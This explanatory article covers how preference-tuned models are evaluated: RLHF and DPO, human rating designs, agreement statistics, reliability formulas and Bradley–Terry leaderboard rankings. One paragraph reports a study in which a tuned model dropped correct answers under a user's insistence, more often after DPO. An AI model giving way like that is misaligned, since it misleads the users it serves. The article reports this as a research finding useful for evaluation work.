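# How preference-tuned language, speech and image models are evaluated, and how the results are used

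## What does it mean for a preference-tuned model to be better?

Preference tuning is a stage in training generative AI models, which produce text, speech, images or video in response to a prompt. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, an earlier and far larger stage in which it learns patterns from a vast amount of text, sound or images. A pretrained language model can continue a document convincingly and still answer a plain question badly, because predicting the next words of a web page is a different task from replying to a person. Preference tuning trains the model further on judgments, from people or other AI models, about which of its outputs are better. Whether the model has then improved depends on what one means by improvement.

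The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt, with the better one marked. Suppose a passenger asks a transit company's assistant why the bus is late. One reply gives the cause and the likely wait, while the other apologises for three sentences and gives neither. A rater who marks the first reply as better has made a preference pair without writing an ideal answer or explaining the choice. Much of the appeal is that this takes little work. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

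The older method uses such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of the language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors also ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The team trained the reward model to give the better output in each pair the higher number. Then the language model generated answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its supervised version,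 because a reward model is only reliable on outputs that resemble those it was trained on.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model and the loop of generating and scoring outputs. It trains the model directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. For each pair, it makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen reference copy of the model, usually the supervised version. It gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Because the model generates nothing during training, DPO is simpler and needs less compute, but it learns only from existing comparisons.

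Many developers now use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical ingredients, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of language models, follows that order. These recipes often use a newer kind of reinforcement learning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as checking each output with a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model. Such a rule can check an arithmetic answer but is little help in judging an apology for a late bus. Because a finished assistant reflects several stages of training, comparing it with the pretrained model reveals little about what preference tuning contributed.

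### What a comparison has to specify

Two careful people asked to write a notice about a late bus will write different notices, and both will be good. In *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that one or a few reference answers cannot cover the range of acceptable outputs for an open-ended task. So a model is better only according to a particular judge, compared with a particular baseline, on a given set of prompts and under a given rule for combining the judgments. Changing any of these can change the result.

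The baseline is the model that the tuned model is compared with, often the same model before tuning. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of equal size in 85% of comparisons. The figure fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions, although InstructGPT itself had not changed. In their survey of the field, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers who propose a new tuning method may not have fully optimised the method they compare it with, which would make the new one look better than it is.

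The choice of prompts affects the result just as much. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for in 2022, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang's team also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. A test made up of classification questions might well have given a different result. The team recognized that prompts customers had written for InstructGPT could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so it repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3, and labelers still preferred InstructGPT.

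The rule for combining judgments matters when there are ties. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of notices, and the tuned model wins 45, loses 35 and ties 20. Its win rate is 45% if a tie counts as a failure to win, 55% if a tie counts as half a win, and about 56% if the analyst excludes ties. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) adapted language models for voice assistants. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, they report that listeners preferred the adapted responses or called a tie in 76.2% of comparisons with the unadapted model. That is a legitimate measure, but an unchanged model could score 100% on it if listeners called every comparison a tie. To rank many models, analysts usually apply a Bradley–Terry model to the pairwise results, which gives each competitor a strength and derives its chance of winning from the difference in strengths.

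### One late bus in text, speech and pictures

A transit company might ask a model to tell passengers that route 14 is running twenty minutes late because a burst water main has closed Mill Road. The company then has to choose how to judge the answer.

The company can ask passengers to judge its delay notices or have software score them. Lan and colleagues still measure automatic methods against human judgment, though it is expensive and hard to reproduce. The company can show two notices and ask which is better (pairwise), or show one and ask for a mark out of seven (single-output). It can compare the notice with one its press office wrote (reference-based), or judge it without a model answer (reference-free). It can also ask for one overall verdict or for a judgment on each criterion, such as whether the notice gives the right cause, states the length of the delay and suggests another route.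 These choices can be combined freely. The InstructGPT labelers gave overall preferences, marks from 1 to 7, and yes-or-no answers on points such as whether the output followed the instruction or made things up. Some automatic measures are coarser, scoring a whole test set at once rather than individual outputs.

The written notice can name the wrong road or present an estimate of twenty minutes as a promise. It can also be accurate but bury the delay under an apology, or be so long that a rater mistakes length for thoroughness. Counting the words it shares with the press office's version would miss many of these faults, since "ten minutes late" and "twenty minutes late" differ by only one word.

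The same notice has new faults when it is read aloud. Brackets and bullet points have no sound, and a listener cannot glance back at the diversion. Cho and colleagues had annotators rate GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts, as text and as synthetic speech, on a scale from 0 to 2. Ratings for relevance, helpfulness and correctness did not differ significantly between the two. The spoken answers scored lower than the text on suitable length (1.44 against 1.70), amount of information (1.59 against 1.72) and ease of understanding (1.77 against 1.84). When annotators marked an answer down for length, it was nearly always because it was too long.

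Whether people read or hear two answers can also change which one they prefer. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group read pairs of answers to 100 prompts and another group listen to them. Based on average ratings, the two groups preferred the same answer for 53 prompts, about what chance would give. Some of the disagreement is noise, since agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear gap in ratings. Even so, the result gives little support for assuming that preference pairs from readers will teach a model to speak well.

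The voice may also mispronounce the street or sound cheerful while announcing the burst main. A common check is word error rate, for which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a program counts the words that differ from the script. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a review of audio research, notes that a system can do well on this measure and still sound robotic.

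If the answer were a picture, perhaps for the screen at the bus stop, it would need to show a bus, the number 14, a blocked road and some sign of a twenty-minute wait. The model may write 41 instead of 14, produce gibberish lettering, or make the leak look like a flood covering the town. Image generators in 2024 often had trouble with prompts that combined several elements, according to Winata and colleagues, and this prompt combines at least four. An image can also look good but leave out the delay entirely. Prompt faithfulness, the degree to which a picture contains what the prompt asked for, is different from visual appeal, and a single overall vote mixes the two.

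### Preferred, more capable, better aligned

Saying that tuning made a model better can mean that judges choose its outputs more often than the baseline's. It can also mean that the model is more capable, so that it solves more problems, gets more facts right, or writes more code that runs. Or it can mean that the model is better aligned, so that it more reliably does what its users or developers intend, even where a judge would not notice a lapse. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence of the others.

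The InstructGPT models are long obsolete, but their results still show that a model can be better by one measure and not by another. Labelers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough gauge of its size) to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. That preference was striking, but it doesn't show that the small model knew more. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, the larger tuned models improved on GPT-3, while the small one did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size.

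Tuning also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the original pretraining back in greatly reduced the drop, while labelers' preferences stayed about the same. Raters' judgments alone would not have revealed the drop in benchmark scores or the later improvement.

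Preference tuning doesn't have to reduce capability, though. *Olmo 3* reports consistent gains at all three training stages, including DPO, for its Think models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning also improved the models more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

OpenAI's researchers said they had aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values". The labelers had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to infer what the customers wanted. The team also changed its criteria during the project. In training, it put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation it asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, saying this was what it really cared about. The team therefore judged the system by a different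 standard from the one used to train its reward model.

An alignment fault can also slip past an ordinary exam. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, and then had a scripted user insist that the answer was wrong. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-3-7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. After DPO the figure was 32%. An exam that stopped at the first answer would have given full marks both times. (This was the Instruct line of the Olmo 3 family, and the benchmark gains above belong to the Think line, so the two findings do not describe one and the same model.)

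### What the field was measuring in 2024

The survey by Winata and colleagues is a useful record of the tools available at that point. Its evaluation chapter lists nine named measures. A journal version followed in 2025.

| Measure | What it judges | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Text answers | A language model compares them with a baseline's answers |
| Chatbot Arena | Text answers | Members of the public vote between two anonymous models |
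| MT-Bench | Text conversations of several turns | A language model judges answers to open-ended questions |
| HELM | Text answers | Seven metrics, including accuracy, calibration, bias and toxicity |
| VHELM | Answers about images | Win rate against the model GPT-4V |
| MMStar | Answers about images | 1,500 questions that experts selected |
| SpeechLMScore | Speech | How probable a speech model finds the sequence of sounds |
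| SpeechBERTScore | Speech | Similarity to a reference recording |
| RewardBench | Reward models | Whether the reward model scores the better of two stored answers higher |

The text measures cover both preference and capability. The survey lists Chatbot Arena under language-model judges, although its votes come from people. The measures for images and speech cover less. VHELM and MMStar test models that look at an image and answer in words. Neither grades images that a model has made, even though the same survey describes a family of methods for tuning image generators. The speech measures don't involve listeners. SpeechLMScore gives higher scores to more predictable speech, so a dull reading of the bus notice could score well.

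The rest of the survey also covers text more than vision or speech. In its main table of tuning methods, nearly every entry is ticked for text, a little over a dozen for vision, and none for speech. It lists about twenty text datasets suitable for preference training and three for vision, the largest of which has more than 500,000 examples. It has no table of datasets for speech, where it describes preference tuning as being in its early stages.

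In March 2025, Broukhim and colleagues searched the literature for a review of preference learning in audio. Of the roughly 500 papers they screened, 30, or 6%, applied preference learning to audio. Because the search terms already required a word such as "audio" or "music", the 6% doesn't directly measure audio's share of preference research. The count of 30 papers between 2010 and 2025 is more informative. Those from before 2021 were mostly about recognising emotion in recordings, and only the later ones were about generating sound.

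## How are people asked to compare outputs, and how far do they agree?

Developers check most automatic measures against human judgments, so a careless human test can make every measure checked against it unreliable. Suppose the transit company shows passengers pairs of delay notices, one from each model, and counts their choices. The value of the count depends on how the company runs the test and on whether a second group of passengers would choose the same way.

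### Setting up the test

The company first needs prompts, ideally delays it really has to announce. It should also check how much the two notices in each pair differ, because people agree more when the choice is easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people decided which of two captions better matched its picture, and two raters agreed 95% of the time on average. But many of the pairs set a very good match against a very bad one, and a test of two competent models will contain few pairs like that.

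Next, the company hides which model wrote what. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small, typical test with 150 pairs of replies. Each pair had one reply from a model before reinforcement learning and one from the same model afterwards. The researchers removed the names, shuffled the order, and had three people answer A, B or tie. Position bias is a tendency to favour an output for its place in the order. Shuffling spreads this bias evenly over both models, though each judgment still contains it. Length can also sway people, which is partly why Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) told every model to answer in 50 words or fewer for the ratings in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

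In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowd workers chose the more "helpful and honest" of two replies from an early Anthropic assistant, so each worker had to decide how to judge a reply that was helpful but slightly false. Asking about each quality separately seems to increase agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately, against 62% for one combined judgment. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), separate questions covered the fidelity and the musicality of two music clips. The answers to the two questions matched for only 61% of pairs, so one overall question would have mixed two rather different preferences.

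Listeners in that music test called a tie 25% of the time on fidelity and 19% on musicality. Without a tie option, many of those answers would have been almost random. With ties allowed, the win rate again depends on how the team counts them. *MusicRL* (2024) describes the tuning of Google's music generator MusicLM. One tuned version won 65% of its comparisons with the original, tied 22.1% and lost 12.9%. The team left out ties and reported a win rate of 83%. Counting each tie as half a win would give 76%.

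Most online tests include an attention check, a question whose answer should be obvious to anyone who is reading. A typical check pairs a sensible reply with nonsense. It is harder to justify removing people merely for disagreeing with others, since their tastes may differ, and removing them may not improve the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not make OpenAI's reward model more accurate.

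That project also gave its labelers paid training on a shared set of comparisons and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers wrote down what they took a summary to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. After this screening and training, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, but their judgments were then no longer independent.

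Experts also disagree. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average and agreed with one another 71% of the time. Experts may well notice errors that a crowd worker would miss, but they still weigh those errors differently.

The third option is to ask the users themselves, who know what they wanted. Public voting sites do this on a large scale. The MusicLM team trained on 300,000 pairwise choices collected from users, but it chose listeners with more than six years' experience of varied musical styles to judge the final models. The team lists this "population gap" as a limitation, since users might not have heard the same improvement as these listeners.

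### Choices, ratings and sliders

A forced choice records which output a person preferred, but not by how much or whether either output was good. For example, a passenger can prefer the less confusing of two confusing notices. Some teams recover part of the missing information by offering degrees of preference, such as "slightly better" and "much better".

People can rate each output on a scale, but they use the scale differently. OpenAI's early preference-tuning project asked labelers to score samples from 1 to 10, then abandoned the method. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains that two good labelers would often rank the samples similarly but give quite different scores, which made it hard to tell which labelers were doing well. Scores also drifted during training because labelers adjusted to the changing model's outputs, so the same score might not have meant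 the same thing early and late in training.

The cleanest comparison of the two formats is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which the same experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. They gave marks from 1 to 5 and chose between paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The experts agreed more when choosing (0.795) than when giving marks (0.697). They made 45,900 choices and gave only 3,750 marks, but the team reports that agreement was still higher for choices when it equalised the number of judgments.

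The choices still had no fixed scale. Nobody had compared paintings across categories, so there was no way to tell whether the top flower painting was better than the top landscape. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose paintings whose marks the experts agreed on and used them to place the rankings on the 1-to-5 scale.

Kirk's team had participants rate replies by dragging a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people would not anchor on round figures or their own earlier scores. These scores can be converted into a ranking, but they also record how strongly someone prefers one reply, which an analyst can't recover from a ranking. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the task is more demanding, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's.

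People may also judge by different criteria when they see two outputs together. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators rated replies from 1 to 7, both when shown alone and when shown in pairs. The two sets of ratings ordered the replies differently in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties are common on a seven-point scale, so some of these mismatches were probably a tie in one set and a narrow preference in the other. Even so, a team that collects ratings of single replies cannot assume they match what people would choose side by side.

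### The same person, asked again

PRISM has become a standard source for studying individual judgment. In late 2023, Kirk's team recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, and had them talk with 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. Participants first described their values and what they wanted from an AI model, then held conversations about anything they liked, about something important to them, and about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated the answers, and the highest-rated model continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. The team gave no guidelines for what counts as a good reply because it wanted to capture differences of opinion. The sample includes a group of 300 from each of Britain and the United States, matched to census figures, but overall it leans towards White, Western and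 educated people.

Because PRISM links each rating to a person, researchers can also use it to tune models to individuals, as *PRISM-X* (2026) does. This only makes sense if a person's preferences are reasonably stable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for PRISM participants who had rated an identical exchange more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

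The 44 cases were selected for their large gaps, so they show that such swings happen but not how common they are. Participants also saw several replies at once, and a greeting may look better beside three bad ones. Still, the researchers found something similar in PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful requests are. When the same person rated two requests that the team considered equivalent in meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. Inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average, so averaging over everyone would not cancel their effect. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

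*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result from a retest. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Choices of "slightly better" were less stable, and the team dropped them from its later tests. The sample is small, but if people match their own choices only about two-thirds of the time, different people are unlikely to agree with each other much more often on the same task.

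Asking people to explain their choices is a weak safeguard, because a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 annotators chose between two replies and then justified their choice on a separate page. In 200 of the trials, that page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Annotators failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many wrote confident reasons for preferring the reply they had rejected. The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, since some annotators who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that fitted the reply they had first chosen.

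### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to misread without knowing how many options the raters had. In OpenAI's 2019 project, pairs of labelers agreed 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they were choosing among four texts, so guessing would have given 25%.

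Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items but disagreed on the only one that either of them rejected. Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, was zero, because two people accepting items at those rates without examining them would be expected to agree just as often.

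Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance with any number of raters and copes with missing answers. It compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement one would expect if answers fell on items at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The analyst decides how much each kind of disagreement counts, so ratings of 6 and 7 can count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 7.

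People often agree little when they judge AI output. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers, screened with attention checks, assessed replies from AI assistants. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others. Agreement can be just as low among professionals. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had translators judge the same translations in three ways. When translators marked errors in one translation at a time, alpha was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. When they chose the better of two translations, it rose only to 0.24 for both language pairs. When they marked errors in two translations side by side, it was 0.25 and 0.36. Most of the gain therefore came from combining comparison with error marking. The researchers had deliberately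 picked systems of similar quality, which made agreement harder.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from some raters being more generous or from noise. In the cross-modal study by Broukhim and colleagues, one group read answers and another heard them. On one subset of 30 prompts, the variance in listeners' ratings was 108.6 from differences between answers, 163.5 from differences between raters and 356.8 from everything else. The ICC is 108.6 divided by the total of 628.9, or 0.17, so one listener's rating is a poor guide to how an answer compares with others.

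Averaging helps, because the differences between items stay the same while independent noise shrinks. If S is the variance from items and N the variance from everything else, one rater's reliability is r = S/(S + N). The average of k raters has only N/k of the noise, so its reliability is S/(S + N/k), which works out as:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The reliability of an average of several ratings can be calculated from r, the reliability of a single rating, with the Spearman–Brown formula. Over all 100 prompts in the cross-modal study, r was 0.312 for audio, with an average of 9.2 raters per answer. The reliability of the averaged audio ratings is therefore 9.2 × 0.312 / (1 + 8.2 × 0.312) = 2.87/3.56, or about 0.81. For text, r was 0.241 with 8.9 raters, which gives 2.14/2.90, or about 0.74. The difference between audio and text was not statistically significant for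 either single or averaged ratings.

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on a well-known set of word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, from which the formula predicted 0.95 for the average of all 13. They then collected two new sets of ratings and found that the averages matched each other with a reliability of 0.94.

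Researchers can also rearrange the formula to plan a test. They need at least 3(1 − r)/r raters to reach a reliability of 0.75, and *PainterBench* (2026) uses this rule to decide how many people should rate each drawing made by a language model. With the cross-modal study's figures, a reliability of 0.75 takes seven listeners or ten readers per answer, while 0.5 takes three listeners or four readers.

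The formula applies to averages of numerical ratings, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. It also assumes that errors are independent, so if every rater favours long answers, adding raters makes the average more consistent without removing the bias. Raters also have habits that affect their ratings across items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

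A team that only wants to know which model is better overall may need fewer raters per item, because noise also averages out across prompts. Song and colleagues got stable rankings of translation systems in all three formats despite the low agreement between raters (alpha). They estimate that simple choices cost about a third less than marking errors.

### Reading and hearing the same answers

For the cross-modal study, Broukhim and colleagues drew 100 prompts from PRISM's unguided conversations, each with two answers, including 25 chosen because their answers differed greatly in length. They used the speech synthesiser Kokoro to record the answers in one neutral voice and checked the recordings by hand. Of 106 people recruited in the United States, 12 failed an attention check, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person judged 20 prompts. They read or heard the two answers one after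 the other, rated both on a hidden 1-to-100 slider, and then chose one or called a tie. Listeners had to play each recording in full before they could replay it.

As the previous section noted, the two groups' average ratings favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that hearing an answer changes which one people like, because when the team split the raters of a single group into random halves, the halves agreed on the winner only about 55% of the time in 30-prompt subsets. This is consistent with the reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.74, which concern ratings across all 200 answers. Part of the variation in those ratings is between prompts, since both answers to an easy question may score well, but picking a winner depends on the smaller difference between two answers to the same prompt.

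There is better evidence that listening to answers instead of reading them affects ratings. A statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when the effect of listening could vary from prompt to prompt. The largest reversal came from a request for an interesting fact about fish. Readers gave 82 to a longer answer with three facts and 48 to a shorter answer with one, while listeners gave them 58 and 91. A listener complained that the longer answer "went off course".

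Readers and listeners both rated longer answers higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers, perhaps because listeners cannot skim. The evidence for that difference is borderline (p = 0.045). Both groups also favoured the second answer, by about 2.6 points, so this recency effect seems to come from presenting answers in sequence rather than from sound.

When listeners picked one answer over the other, their ratings of the two differed by 28 points on average, compared with 42 for readers. A developer who treats any gap under 30 points as a tie would discard many real preferences from listeners.

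The study also compared these outsiders with the PRISM users who had held the original conversations. Readers' ratings averaged within half a point of the users', while listeners' averaged about seven points higher. The readers' result is reassuring about the overall level of the ratings, but similar averages don't show that readers and users liked the same answers.

Three families of AI models also rated the answers. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human average by 14 points for text and 12 for audio, and were higher than the original users' ratings in both. They were more useful for predicting where people would agree. In the 20% of prompts where GPT-4o's ratings of the two answers were furthest apart, a single person favored the same answer as the full group 76–78% of the time. In the 20% where they were closest, the figure was 49–52%, no better than guessing. The team suggests using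 two human raters for prompts where GPT-4o's ratings are clearly apart and three for the others.

The team tried three other voices on 30 prompts to check whether the neutral voice explained the listeners' smaller gaps. Two gave much the same result as the neutral voice. With the most expressive one, whose pitch varied nearly twice as much, the difference between listeners' and readers' gaps shrank by about 61%, though not statistically significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. That voice also spoke faster and came from a different synthesiser, so expressiveness may not be the cause. In a second experiment, participants heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it. Gaps stayed small when one voice played both speakers but widened when each speaker had a different voice.

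All the answers were written for reading. The results therefore apply to the common practice of converting text data into speech, and people might respond differently to answers written to be heard. The team also screened out offensive and distressing material, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge refusals or safety.

Earlier work on preference data mostly reported raw agreement, and the figures people quote together measure different things. The last row comes from *TaP* (2025), which is about generating preference data.

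| Source | Whose judgments | What they judged | Agreement | Guessing would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Two labelers | Four texts | 38–46% | 25% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two labelers | Two summaries | 72% | 50% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowd workers | Two chat replies | 63% | 50% |
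| *MusicRL* | The research team and the original users | Two music clips | 60% | 50% |
| *TaP* | Human annotators | Two replies, ties allowed | Nearly 80% | About 33% if all three answers are equally common |

The music figure is based on 156 comparisons, and the 63% measures crowd workers' agreement with Anthropic's researchers, not with each other. The cross-modal study's ICCs of 0.31 and 0.24 don't belong in this table because they describe ratings rather than choices. The closest comparable figure from that study is how often one person picked the same winner as the whole group, which was about 60% for both audio and text. This is close to the music and chat figures, but slightly inflated because each person's ratings also counted towards the group's.

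Collecting more votes per pair would help. In OpenAI's summarisation data, using the most common answer from three labelers, rather than one labeler's answer, raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons, which is sensible when training a reward model on tens of thousands of pairs. A transit company choosing between two particular notices would do better to ask more passengers about those two.

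## How do votes become a ranking, and how far can the ranking be trusted?

The simplest summary of a preference test is the win rate, which was 56% for the transit company's tuned model (45 wins and 35 losses, leaving out 20 ties). Another set of passengers would have produced a somewhat different figure, and the standard error estimates how far such figures typically stray:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

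Here the win rate p is 0.56 and the number of votes n is 80, so the standard error is about 0.055. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 45% to 67%. That range includes 50%, so the company can't yet tell whether tuning helped. If it ran ten times as many comparisons and got the same proportions, the interval would shrink to 53–60%.

The formula assumes that the votes are independent. If 20 passengers had judged four pairs each, one passenger who hated apologies would have affected four votes, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. The company could allow for this by resampling whole passengers, rather than single votes, many times and measuring how much the win rate varies.

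### Turning wins into strengths

Win rates are hard to compare once models face different opponents, because 60% against weak models may be a worse result than 50% against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by working from the difference between two models' strengths, θA and θB:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

Two models of equal strength are each predicted to win 50% of the time. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the ranking method multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if A and C have never met. This means far fewer comparisons are needed, but it relies on the strong assumption that a single number can describe each model's strength. One number can't describe a model that wins on poetry and loses on code, or three models that each beat the next in a circle.

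Analysts estimate the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means they choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A computer does this by maximising the sum, over all votes, of log P(winner beats loser). At the maximum, each model's actual number of wins equals the number the estimated strengths predict against the opponents it faced. With only two models, the difference in strength is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. For the transit company that is log(45/35), or 0.25. Adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing, so analysts fix one model's strength and measure the others from it.

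The basic model does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, added them by counting each win or loss as two identical results and each tie as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*). A tie therefore counted as half a win for each side and moved their estimated strengths closer together.

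Most rankings convert strengths to a scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400))

The conversion multiplies θ by about 173.7, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, and adds an arbitrary constant. The tuned notice-writer leads its baseline by 44 points if the company drops ties and by 35 if it counts them as half-wins. Chatbot Arena chose its constant so that one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 1,114, so a score of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to other scores in the same ranking. People often call these scores Elo scores, after the chess system that the site first used, but Elo updates scores after each match, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once.

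### Reading Arena's text ranking

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now simply Arena, opened in 2023 and is the best-known ranking of this kind. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models and 9,241,799 votes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 publishes a weekly digest of the rankings. These figures for 23 to 29 November come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026):

| Place | Model | Score, with 95% interval | Votes |
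|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 |

The leader is 24 points ahead of the seventh model. Putting 24 into the formula gives 53.4%, so of every 100 decisive votes between the two, the leader should win about 53. How many votes would a direct test need to detect so small an advantage? The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are really equal:

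n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Detecting a win rate of p = 0.534 takes about 1,650 decisive votes. The leader's 7-point advantage over second place corresponds to a win rate of 51.0%, which would take about 19,300 to detect. The leader had received only 4,255 votes in total, against all its opponents. The Bradley–Terry fit does not need every pair to meet that often, because it also uses results against shared opponents, but it cannot make up for so few votes on the leader. The intervals of the top two overlap, so their order is weak evidence that the leader is better.

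Arena now reports a rank spread beside each place to show this. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits exceed its lower limit. The leader's lower limit is 1517, and three other models have upper limits above that, so its spread is about 1 to 4. Gemini 4 Neon, in third place, could be anywhere from first to tenth or lower.

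Rankings built from fewer votes can look implausible when the rank spread isn't shown. One view of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), based on 52,096 votes, had a Baidu model in first place after 179 votes, with an interval of ± 47 points and a rank spread of 1 to 38. Weekly changes in rank should be read with the same caution. In the last week of November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 overtook Claude Fable 5.2 for seventh place, with one point between them.

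### How Arena collects votes

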